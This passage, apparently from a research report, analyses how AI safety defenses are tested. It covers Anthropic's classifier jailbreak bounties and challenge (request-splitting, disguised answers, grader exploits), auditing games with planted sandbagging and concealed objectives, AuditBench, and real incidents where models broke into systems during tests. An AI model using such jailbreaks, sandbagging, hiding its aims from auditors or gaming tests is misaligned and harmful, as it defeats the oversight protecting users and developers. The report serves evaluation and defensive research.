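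For a project with ten steps, the chance of success falls from 60% (0.95¹⁰) to 7% (0.77¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues caution that real steps are not independent and that a novice could recover from some mistakes by asking more questions.

A grading program judges each answer by listing the main points in an unguarded model's answers to the same question and counting how many the new answer contains. An answer usually passes if it scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions in Anthropic's first contest and on all eight in later ones.

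### The bounty on a prototype

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system the company had not yet released. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours looking for jailbreaks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and on reports from participants, who may have overstated their hours.

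Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try again. None of their 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best report had five passing answers. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

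Many of the high scores overstated how dangerous the answers were, because participants had found a weakness in the grading as much as in the classifiers. They often reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or got Claude to write a very long answer that happened to mention many of the listed points.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but it would have been a breach in a test of the whole product, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

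The main weakness of the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The bounty showed that such classifiers could withstand a large red team if their operator tolerated many false alarms, but not how well a version fit for release would perform.

### The redesign

To reduce wrongful refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and added training data. They also used a smaller model for the classifiers and limited the new rules to chemical weapons. The red team had not attacked this version, so the researchers tested it with software-generated jailbreaks. Of these, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

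The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test, so people with technical questions would notice the classifiers more.

Sharma and colleagues call the jailbreaks "held-out", and 5,681 of them used techniques that were not used to rewrite training examples. But the designers knew some of these techniques from their own attacks on prototypes. The withheld attacks were not used in training, but they probably influenced tuning, because the designers chose the thresholds that, within set limits on false alarms, caught the most attacks in a jailbreak dataset that apparently included them.

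The withheld attacks may also have been easier to catch, since the classifier that reads answers did better on them than on the other attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar techniques disrupted Claude's answers more and so made them look suspicious.

They also replayed a sample of the red team's prompts against a redesigned version that used the prototype's rules. The redesigned version let fewer attacks through than the prototype while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the replayed attacks may not be representative, because the red team had aimed them at the prototype. Jain and colleagues found the same problem when they replayed attacks recorded on one model against another.

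### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude with classifiers meant to block help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer passed. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout so that people could look for weaknesses in a single version.

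Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the last two days, including a team that used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's method borderline universal, because the prompt had to include parts of the answer to one question and be changed for some others. The four entrants received $55,000 in total.

In earlier automated tests, Sharma and colleagues had found that no single technique in their generated jailbreaks worked on all ten test questions. They took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks, but people in the challenge found one within a week. Anthropic would have reported no breach if the challenge had ended after five days.

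The two contests don't establish that the redesign weakened the classifiers, even though the prototype withstood a longer test. The contests differed in their questions, participants and feedback, and one universal jailbreak is too few to compare rates. Anthropic also gave no false positive rate for the version in the challenge. The nearest figure is the increase of 0.38 points measured on the redesigned system.

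### Release and the versions that followed

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another bounty, with a top reward of $25,000, on an updated version of its classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty ended on 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as the first model released under its stricter safety standard.

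The results of the later red-teaming appeared in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports two kinds of attack that got past the "last-generation" system of two separate classifiers. One splits a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. The other gets Claude to disguise its answer so that only someone who has read the request can understand it. The designers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request.

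Running the exchange classifier on all traffic took 50% more computing power than the old arrangement. The next version used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's activations did the screening, which cut the computing power needed to about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier used.

The paper measures a red team's success mainly by serious breaches, meaning attacks that passed on more than five of the eight questions. It counts queries rather than hours because the campaigns differed in size.

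| Version | Model guarded | Red-team queries | Serious breaches | Breaches that passed on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

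Top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system, and 100 hours on the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and its only serious breach took 30 hours.

Anthropic writes in its summary of the work that a bounty on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak. This conflicts with both the prototype's bounty, which turned up none, and the table, which lists four. The public challenge did produce one. A count of breaches is of little use unless the developer also says which version the red team attacked.

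The summary also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the last-generation system in the table. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

### Whether the final version is stronger

The final version had the lowest rate of serious breaches, at one in 198,000 queries. But it also faced the fewest queries. If it were exactly as weak as the last-generation system, the expected number of universal jailbreaks would be

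4 × 198,000 / 695,000 = 1.14

If breaches occur at random, the chance of finding none is then e^−1.14, or 32%. The serious breaches are somewhat better evidence, because the old rate would produce 3.7 of them on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but an attacker may send thousands of variations on one idea, so the real uncertainty is larger.

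Anthropic had also changed the contest. For the last two versions, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old questions with their grading guides, which should have helped them. It also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Participants may therefore have reported fewer partial successes for reasons unrelated to the classifiers.

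There is still good reason to expect some improvement, because the exchange classifier receives information that the old classifiers lacked, but the table alone does not show how large it is.

The two-stage version shows how much a result can depend on the red team. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found one jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

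### What hours without a breach are worth

Anthropic argues that hours are useful evidence because a defense can be useful without being perfect. If even skilled people need weeks to find a universal jailbreak, most would-be attackers will give up. Some things were also easier in the contests than they would be in practice. A real attacker has no grader and can test instructions for a weapon only by following them, and Anthropic can investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers.

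Successful jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. On a graduate-level science test, two attacks that hid both the request and the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The designers find this only partly reassuring, because the difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The hours of testing give a rough upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks. If these jailbreaks came at random and at a steady rate, T hours without one would give 95% confidence that the rate was below 3/T. For the prototype's 4,720 hours, the limit is one per 1,570 hours. For the low estimate of 3,242 hours, it is one per 1,080.

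The weak point is the assumption that attackers succeed at a steady rate. In the public challenge, nobody succeeded for five days, and then four entrants passed all the levels in two days. Attackers learn as they go, and an hour of work by a specialist with automated tools reveals far more than an hour by a beginner. A hundred people who each try the same ten ideas add many hours but little information. The limit therefore applies only to that group of attackers, using those methods on that version.

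Red-teaming results also depend on participants' incentives. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants were paid once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for stronger jailbreaks. The public challenge opened with no prize, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a critic who objected to doing the company's work "with no reward". Anthropic announced prizes two days later. Even $35,000 may be small compared with what a working jailbreak is worth to a government or a terrorist group.

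Another limit is that the participants in the first bounty differed from real attackers. Anthropic chose them partly for their ethical judgment, a sensible precaution when handing out questions about weapons. These objections make long tests less conclusive, but the tests are still useful. Anthropic would have learned a great deal from a breach after two hours, so it also learned something from seeing none after thousands of hours.

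### What each stage of testing can inform

During design, a red team looks for weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. Anthropic gave several early versions of its jailbreak classifiers to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Their testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to improve later versions. Designers can use such testing to decide what to change next, but it does not measure the breach rate of the revised version.

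Once the designers had built the exchange classifier to stop split requests and disguised answers, those two families of attack were no longer withheld from them. Testing the new version on those attacks could show only whether the repair worked.

The designers partly dealt with this by testing their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used to train a classifier. This prevents a classifier from doing well by recognizing one person's habits, but two people can easily use the same trick. The designers also used these exchanges to choose the weights when they combined two classifiers. Equal weights did nearly as well for the combination they favored, so this probably made little difference to its score.

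A test after the freeze, like the antivirus tests or the February challenge, can estimate how well one version of a defense holds up. If the developer then fixes a weakness that the red team found, the defense improves, but the estimate no longer applies to it. A new estimate requires another freeze and attackers with new ideas. Developers are reluctant to leave a known weakness unfixed just to keep the estimate valid, so they have to plan for a second test.

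Around release, the red team should attack the complete product. The May bounty ended just before Anthropic released the classifiers with a different Claude model from the one tested. Based on their earlier results, the designers argue that the classifiers affect robustness far more than the underlying model does. That may be true, but the software error in the first bounty was in neither the classifiers nor the model, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that such errors can create effective jailbreaks.

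Testing after release can reveal attacks that did not exist before the freeze. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts reports at any time on the classifiers guarding its most advanced model, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals biological threats. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. The company learns from these efforts when to make repairs, but the classifiers may change between reports, so a year of reports is not a year-long test of any one version.

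The ongoing bounty's rules also make its results hard for outsiders to check. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and Anthropic may use everything they submit for research and development. Secrecy keeps dangerous methods from spreading, but it also prevents outside researchers from telling whether a new report describes a new family of attacks or a variation on an old one.

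*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) says that a new classifier on the model Fable 5 blocks one previously reported jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The designers knew about that technique when they built the classifier, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new attack.

None of these tests applies where the classifiers are switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this gap in its own risk report. A bounty on the classifiers could not have found it, because participants attack a system with the filters running. Finding it requires listing every route to the model and checking that the filters are on for each.

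## Blind audits of models with planted hidden behaviors

Anthropic gave the people who attacked its classifiers a list of questions, so they knew what they were looking for. Someone who audits a new model before its release has no such list. The model may have picked up a harmful habit or aim in training without its developers noticing, and the auditor has to find out whether it did and, if so, what it learned.

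Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and a second team tries to find it. The first team knows what the behavior is, so it can check whether the second team found it. Such a behavior is called a planted failure. The trojans that Casper and colleagues used to test latent training are one example.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

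Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Marks's team trained a chatbot to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, so that the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. A biased one might score long answers higher even when short ones are just as good.

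Of the four teams, only the one without access to the model's internals and training data failed to find the hidden objective. This suggests that access matters, but the evidence is weak, because if access made no difference and one team happened to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was this one.

The game did not measure false alarms. All four teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective, so an auditor who suspects every model would have been right to suspect this one.

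### What blindness adds

People who test a detector on a withheld attack family may know that family well enough to choose a tool that suits it or adjust the settings until the tool finds it. In a blind audit, the investigators must decide what to ask, which tools to use and which clues to follow without knowing what behavior was planted.

The last of these decisions may be the hardest. Suppose a tool lists 50 concepts active inside a model, one of which is government regulation. An investigator who already knows the model is biased against AI regulation will notice that entry at once, but a blind investigator has 49 other leads to follow, most of them worthless.

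Once auditors learn the answer to an auditing game, they cannot play it again with the same model, whereas a published attack family loses its value gradually. Comparing two tools therefore requires either two groups of equally skilled auditors or two models that are equally hard to investigate, and skilled auditors are scarce.

### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did measure false alarms. A model sandbags when it conceals how capable it is, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous knowledge. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models, two of which sandbagged by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that these two still had the ability they were hiding, the red team had to show that the password raised their accuracy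 by at least ten percentage points.

The other three models were decoys that did not sandbag. The red team could give any of the five odd behaviors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, as long as these did not affect the test results. A blue team of three or four people then had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, they also had a weaker model known not to be sandbagging.

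| Round | Methods allowed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with five simpler models | Reading transcripts, varying prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Final, phase one | The same, plus probes for deception | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final, phase two | Further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

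In phase one, the blue team wrongly flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified one of the five models correctly. Labeling every model innocent would have got three right. The organizers did not tell the blue team its score between phases because both used the same five models.

The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like genuine errors. The decoys' odd habits made them look like sandbaggers. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered the probes, so the blue team could not tell which readings to trust.

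Further training worked better. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, the model regained its full ability. Such training is therefore a promising way to remove sandbagging, but less useful for detecting it, because it also improved some models that were not sandbagging.

After the game, the two teams worked together on techniques the blue team had not tried, and several looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those techniques, because the investigators now knew which models had the hidden behavior. They also give no general detection rate, because they had only ten models and one blue team.

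### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AI agents can make up for the shortage of blind auditors because they start each investigation with no memory of the last one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses them this way, and *AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviors. One model flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

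The researchers planted each behavior in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of hiding it. To instill a behavior, they used either of these methods:

- In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In document training, it learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model of the same name had shown the behavior.

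Many of the models then admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that produced confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models again. The simpler training method taught the models only to imitate the rewritten answers, while the stronger one, KTO, also taught them to avoid the original confessions.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An automated grader counted a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. Every model had a planted behavior and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the success rates, like the results of the 2025 game, don't measure false alarms.

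| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the auditing program Petri | 30.9% |
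| Chat, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers. Without the helper, the same techniques did not help on average, partly because the investigator seldom used them. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did.

Tools that read or change a model's activations did worse overall than the three tools with a helper, but they were valuable in some cases. On one version of the model, the investigator found the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone. That rose to eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognizable concepts, and to 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

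### How the planting method changed the results

The same 14 behaviors appear in all four groups of models, so differences between the groups come from how the researchers planted and hid the behaviors. The investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on models with document training and the simpler concealment, but 22.2% on models with transcript training and KTO.

The best tool depended even more on the planting method. When models were trained on documents, having them continue raw text revealed the behavior in 86.6% of runs under the simpler concealment and 82.6% under KTO. This makes sense because a model that learned its behavior from documents will tend to write similar documents when it continues raw text. On models with transcript training and KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

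The KTO models are also, in a sense, a withheld family, because the 12 models on which the researchers tested the tools during development, covering six behaviors, all had the simpler concealment. On document-trained models, tools that use activations beat plain chat by 6.7 points when the concealment was the simpler kind, but fell 3.5 points behind it when the concealment was KTO. A developer who had tested these tools only on models with the simpler concealment would have expected them to help on the KTO models too.

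Nobody knows which of the four groups, if any, a real hidden failure would most resemble, so *AuditBench* recommends testing every tool on models trained in several ways.

### Clues that investigators misread

An investigator can misidentify a planted behavior even when a tool reveals evidence of it. One planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed concepts related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

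Investigators' expectations also affected what they looked for. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators who had read its summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as those with chat alone, and many of them looked for signs of self-preservation, which the others almost never considered. Those with the summaries did better at detecting a model that agrees with users who are wrong, finding this behavior in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

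A tool designed around the failures that worry its designers can draw investigators' attention away from failures nobody foresaw. Investigators without such a tool also have their own expectations. Running several audits from different starting points, with no shared notes until the end, would probably catch more than giving one investigator every tool.

Automated investigators don't stay blind either. The 14 behaviors are now public, so a future model trained on descriptions of them may guess them from memory. The people who improve the tools also already know which behaviors were planted.

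### Planted failures and natural ones

Auditing games are useful in practice only if success at finding planted failures predicts success at finding natural ones, which arise in training without anyone intending them. There are good reasons to think planted failures are easier to find. Researchers usually plant a behavior with a short burst of training on one subject, which changes a small, recognizable part of the model's activations. A natural failure might be spread more thinly across what the model has learned. Investigators in a game also expect to find something, so they keep looking when an ordinary auditor might stop. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that passwords may also make hidden abilities easier to recover.

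In other respects, planted behaviors may be harder to detect than those that arise in ordinary training. A red team can train a model specifically to defeat the auditors, which ordinary training doesn't necessarily do. The sandbagging models in the UK game had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it first. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might reveal that decision in the written reasoning that many current models produce before answering. But a model capable of such a decision might also notice the audit and adapt to it, which a model with a fixed planted habit cannot do.

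How well a planted behavior stands in for one that arises by accident probably depends on the kind of failure. A model trained to flatter is probably a fair stand-in for a chatbot that has drifted into flattery, because both flatter people all the time and an auditor only has to talk to them. We can learn less from a planted saboteur about a model that would sabotage its developer only under rare conditions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the auditing methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two that had not. But the three saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage. Even for overt saboteurs, three successes out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as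 37%.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize an audit. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily one can tell Petri's conversations from real use. The audits averaged 4.6% on a realism score, which rose to 32.8% when Petri had real instructions, tools and code to work with. The models cheated on their coding tasks about as often as before, so the lack of realism did not seem to distort the result for this behavior. It might still do so for a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is checking.

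Natural failures provide a check on auditing methods that planted failures cannot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company didn't find the fourth case, which happened in January, until August, while gathering material to share with outside evaluators.

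Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four cases and no others that it rated as serious. The result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet but is weak evidence about other kinds of failure, because Claude did not review transcripts without signs of internet access. Finding the four cases again was also easier than finding them the first time, because the scan's designers knew what such a case looked like. The first search had missed the fourth case because it did not cover the transcripts containing it. An auditing game cannot reveal this kind of mistake when the organizers give investigators the right model at the start.

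### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic had to go from studying planted failures to judging whether its models had natural ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Misalignment here means having aims the developers did not intend. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, how the company trained the current models, and its assessment of their behavior.

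The last of these depends on how often the assessment would catch a problem that was really there. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model is misaligned, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.10 × miss rate / (0.10 × miss rate + 0.90)

If a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1% when the assessment misses one misaligned model in ten, but only to about 8% when it misses eight in ten. Planted failures are the main way to estimate the miss rate, and the estimate applies to natural failures only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

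METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' capabilities still being limited, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

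The reviewers could accept the conclusion that risk was low without trusting the audits behind it, because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. As models become more capable, that reason weakens, and the case for low risk has to rest on detection, which the reviewers trusted least.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its evidence and ran no audit themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

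METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in March, when it reviewed an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It questioned how sensitive Anthropic's assessment was, because the model might have recognized that it was being tested and because the assessment had missed some minor misbehavior. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But the fourth break-in, which involved an early version of the same model, had happened two months before the review, and nobody had noticed it yet. Although it happened in a test rather than in public use, it shows that an absence of known incidents is weak evidence unless someone has looked for them thoroughly.

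Anthropic accepts some of these points. Its report lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

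Tests with more planted failures could settle part of this disagreement. Anthropic has shown that its audit catches models that sabotage without trying to hide it. It could run the same audit on models that do hide it, with the sabotage planted in several different ways, and mix in models with no planted behavior without telling the auditors which are which. Poor results would directly confirm METR's doubts, while good results would reduce them but leave open how closely planted failures resemble ones that arise on their own.

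## How to report a result on withheld attacks

Anthropic's audit caught three overt saboteurs out of three, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The same calculation applies to withheld attack families. Suppose an evaluator withholds nine families and the defense catches all nine. The evaluator needs to define "catching" a family, for example as letting through no more than 5% of its attacks.

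Assume that the nine families are random draws from all those the defense will meet, and that it would miss a share p of them. Its chance of a perfect score is then (1 − p)⁹. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 0.28

A defense that misses 28% of attack families would still catch all nine withheld families about one time in 20. A defense that catches all nine may miss far fewer than 28%, but nine families are too few to show it.

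| Families tested | Upper bound if the defense misses none | Upper bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 9 | 28% | 43% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 families without a miss, and most of the withheld-family tests described so far used fewer than 20.

### Thousands of prompts from the same nine families

An evaluator who runs 1,000 prompts from each of the nine families has 9,000 results. If the defense blocks every prompt, the same formula with 9,000 in place of nine gives an upper bound of 0.03%. That bound applies to new prompts from these nine families but not to prompts from a tenth. A defense that recognizes encoded text will probably block the thousandth encoded request for the same reason as the first, so the extra encoded prompts provide almost no evidence about how it handles role-play.

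Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which arises whenever people in the same town or school resemble one another. For estimating an average attack success rate, the number of independent results that the prompts are worth is

families × prompts per family / (1 + (prompts per family − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. If r is 0.5, ten prompts from each of nine families are worth about 16 independent results. A thousand from each are worth 18, and no number of prompts can raise the total further. Adding a tenth family raises the limit to 20.

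Testing more prompts from a family measures its success rate more precisely. If 20 attacks from a family all fail, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, but if 1,000 fail, the upper bound is 0.3%. An evaluator therefore needs enough prompts to decide whether the defense catches a family, and should use the rest of the budget to find more families.

### Why families are rarely random draws

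The 28% bound depends on random sampling, and evaluators rarely sample families at random. They choose families that other researchers have published, that software can generate easily, or that a program can grade. There is no complete list of future attack families to sample from. The chosen families may also share a mechanism, in which case nine successes are weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be.

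Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least some sampling bias, meaning unrepresentative data, in 90% of them. They accept that researchers often can't remove this bias, so they suggest building several estimates of the data a defense will face and analyzing each separately, instead of mixing data from incompatible sources.

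The share of attack families that a defense misses is a poor measure of the risk from attackers who can keep trying families until one works. Suppose a defense misses only 5% of families, which is about the best that a perfect score on 59 families can establish. An attacker who tries 20 randomly chosen families has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that gets through.

An evaluator can justify a limited claim about a defense by testing it on a random sample of withheld attacks. Suppose someone who hasn't seen the defense's results collects every jailbreak published in the six months after the freeze date and sorts them into 40 families. The evaluator draws nine families at random, and the defense catches all nine. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the defense would miss no more than ten of the 40. This claim covers only jailbreaks published in those six months.

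NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in AI 800-3 that evaluators of language models explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing their results. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* explains that common benchmark practices often rely on implicit assumptions. A report on withheld attack families can state its assumption in one sentence, such as "the bound assumes that these nine families are a random sample of those the defense will face". If the evaluator doesn't believe this assumption, the report should give the nine results without a bound on future families, or present the bound as a best case.

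### How a withheld score becomes a tuning score

The bound also assumes that the team tested only one version of the defense. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each of which would miss 30% of families. Each has a 4% chance of catching all nine withheld families by luck. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one catches all nine is 56%. The team will then probably have a perfect score to publish, with a 28% bound that is below the true miss rate of 30%.

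Choosing a version by its score on the withheld families turns them into tuning data. If all 20 versions existed before the team saw any scores, a simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20:

1 − (0.05/20)^(1/9) = 0.49

The upper bound rises from 28% to 49%. This correction is too small if the team designed more versions after seeing some scores, because those scores also influenced the new designs.

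Arp and colleagues call it test snooping when researchers experiment on the test data before the final evaluation. It is one form of data snooping, in which a defense benefits from information that its designers would not have in practice. They found at least partial data snooping in 73% of the 30 papers. Some forms are easy to overlook, such as calculating word frequencies over the whole dataset before splitting off the test set, or dropping test items because their labels are uncertain. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

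The most direct remedy is to use different attack families for choosing a version of the defense and for the final test. A team with 12 families could compare versions on three and keep the other nine sealed, preferably with someone outside the team. Arp and colleagues recommend setting test data aside during collection and storing it separately until the final evaluation. The separation accomplishes little unless the sealed families differ from those used to choose the version.

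If a team needs more than one attempt, the evaluator can limit the number of submissions and return only whether each version passed. The team can tune much less to a pass or fail than to nine separate scores. The report should then include the number of versions the team submitted. Arp and colleagues also advise researchers who use well-known datasets to add experiments on recent data.

### Registering the test in advance

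Researchers can also mislead readers by choosing the analysis after seeing the results. A team that planned to report the average over nine attack families might drop one on which the defense did badly and call it unrealistic. Teams can guard against this by registering their plan before the test, in a dated document that states which families they will use, what counts as catching an attack, where the threshold is, and which result would count as failure.

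The evaluator can register a test without revealing the attacks by publishing a cryptographic hash of the sealed test file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer who is later shown the file can check that it matches the hash.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) used registration to test a defense for models with public weights. Anyone who has the weights can edit them so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. The defense trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers once this attack succeeds. The main measure is the share of the attacked model's answers that have a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written. The registered pass mark was 40%, and there were also limits on how much the defense could change the model's normal behavior.

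Russinovich required each attack to remove the model's refusals and produce harmful answers before evaluating the defense. If an attack failed this check, Russinovich searched for a stronger one. Without the check, a badly executed attack would have looked like a success for the defense.

Seven of the eight models passed. The eighth had a fatal flaw in only 20% of its answers, and the paper reports it as a failure. The range of 51–90% in the paper's summary covers only the seven that passed, and the range for all eight starts at 20%. One of the seven was released after Russinovich had finalized the training method and the test set, and 52% of its answers to 100 fresh requests had a fatal flaw. This is good evidence that the method works on a model its designer had not planned for, but it doesn't test a new kind of attack.

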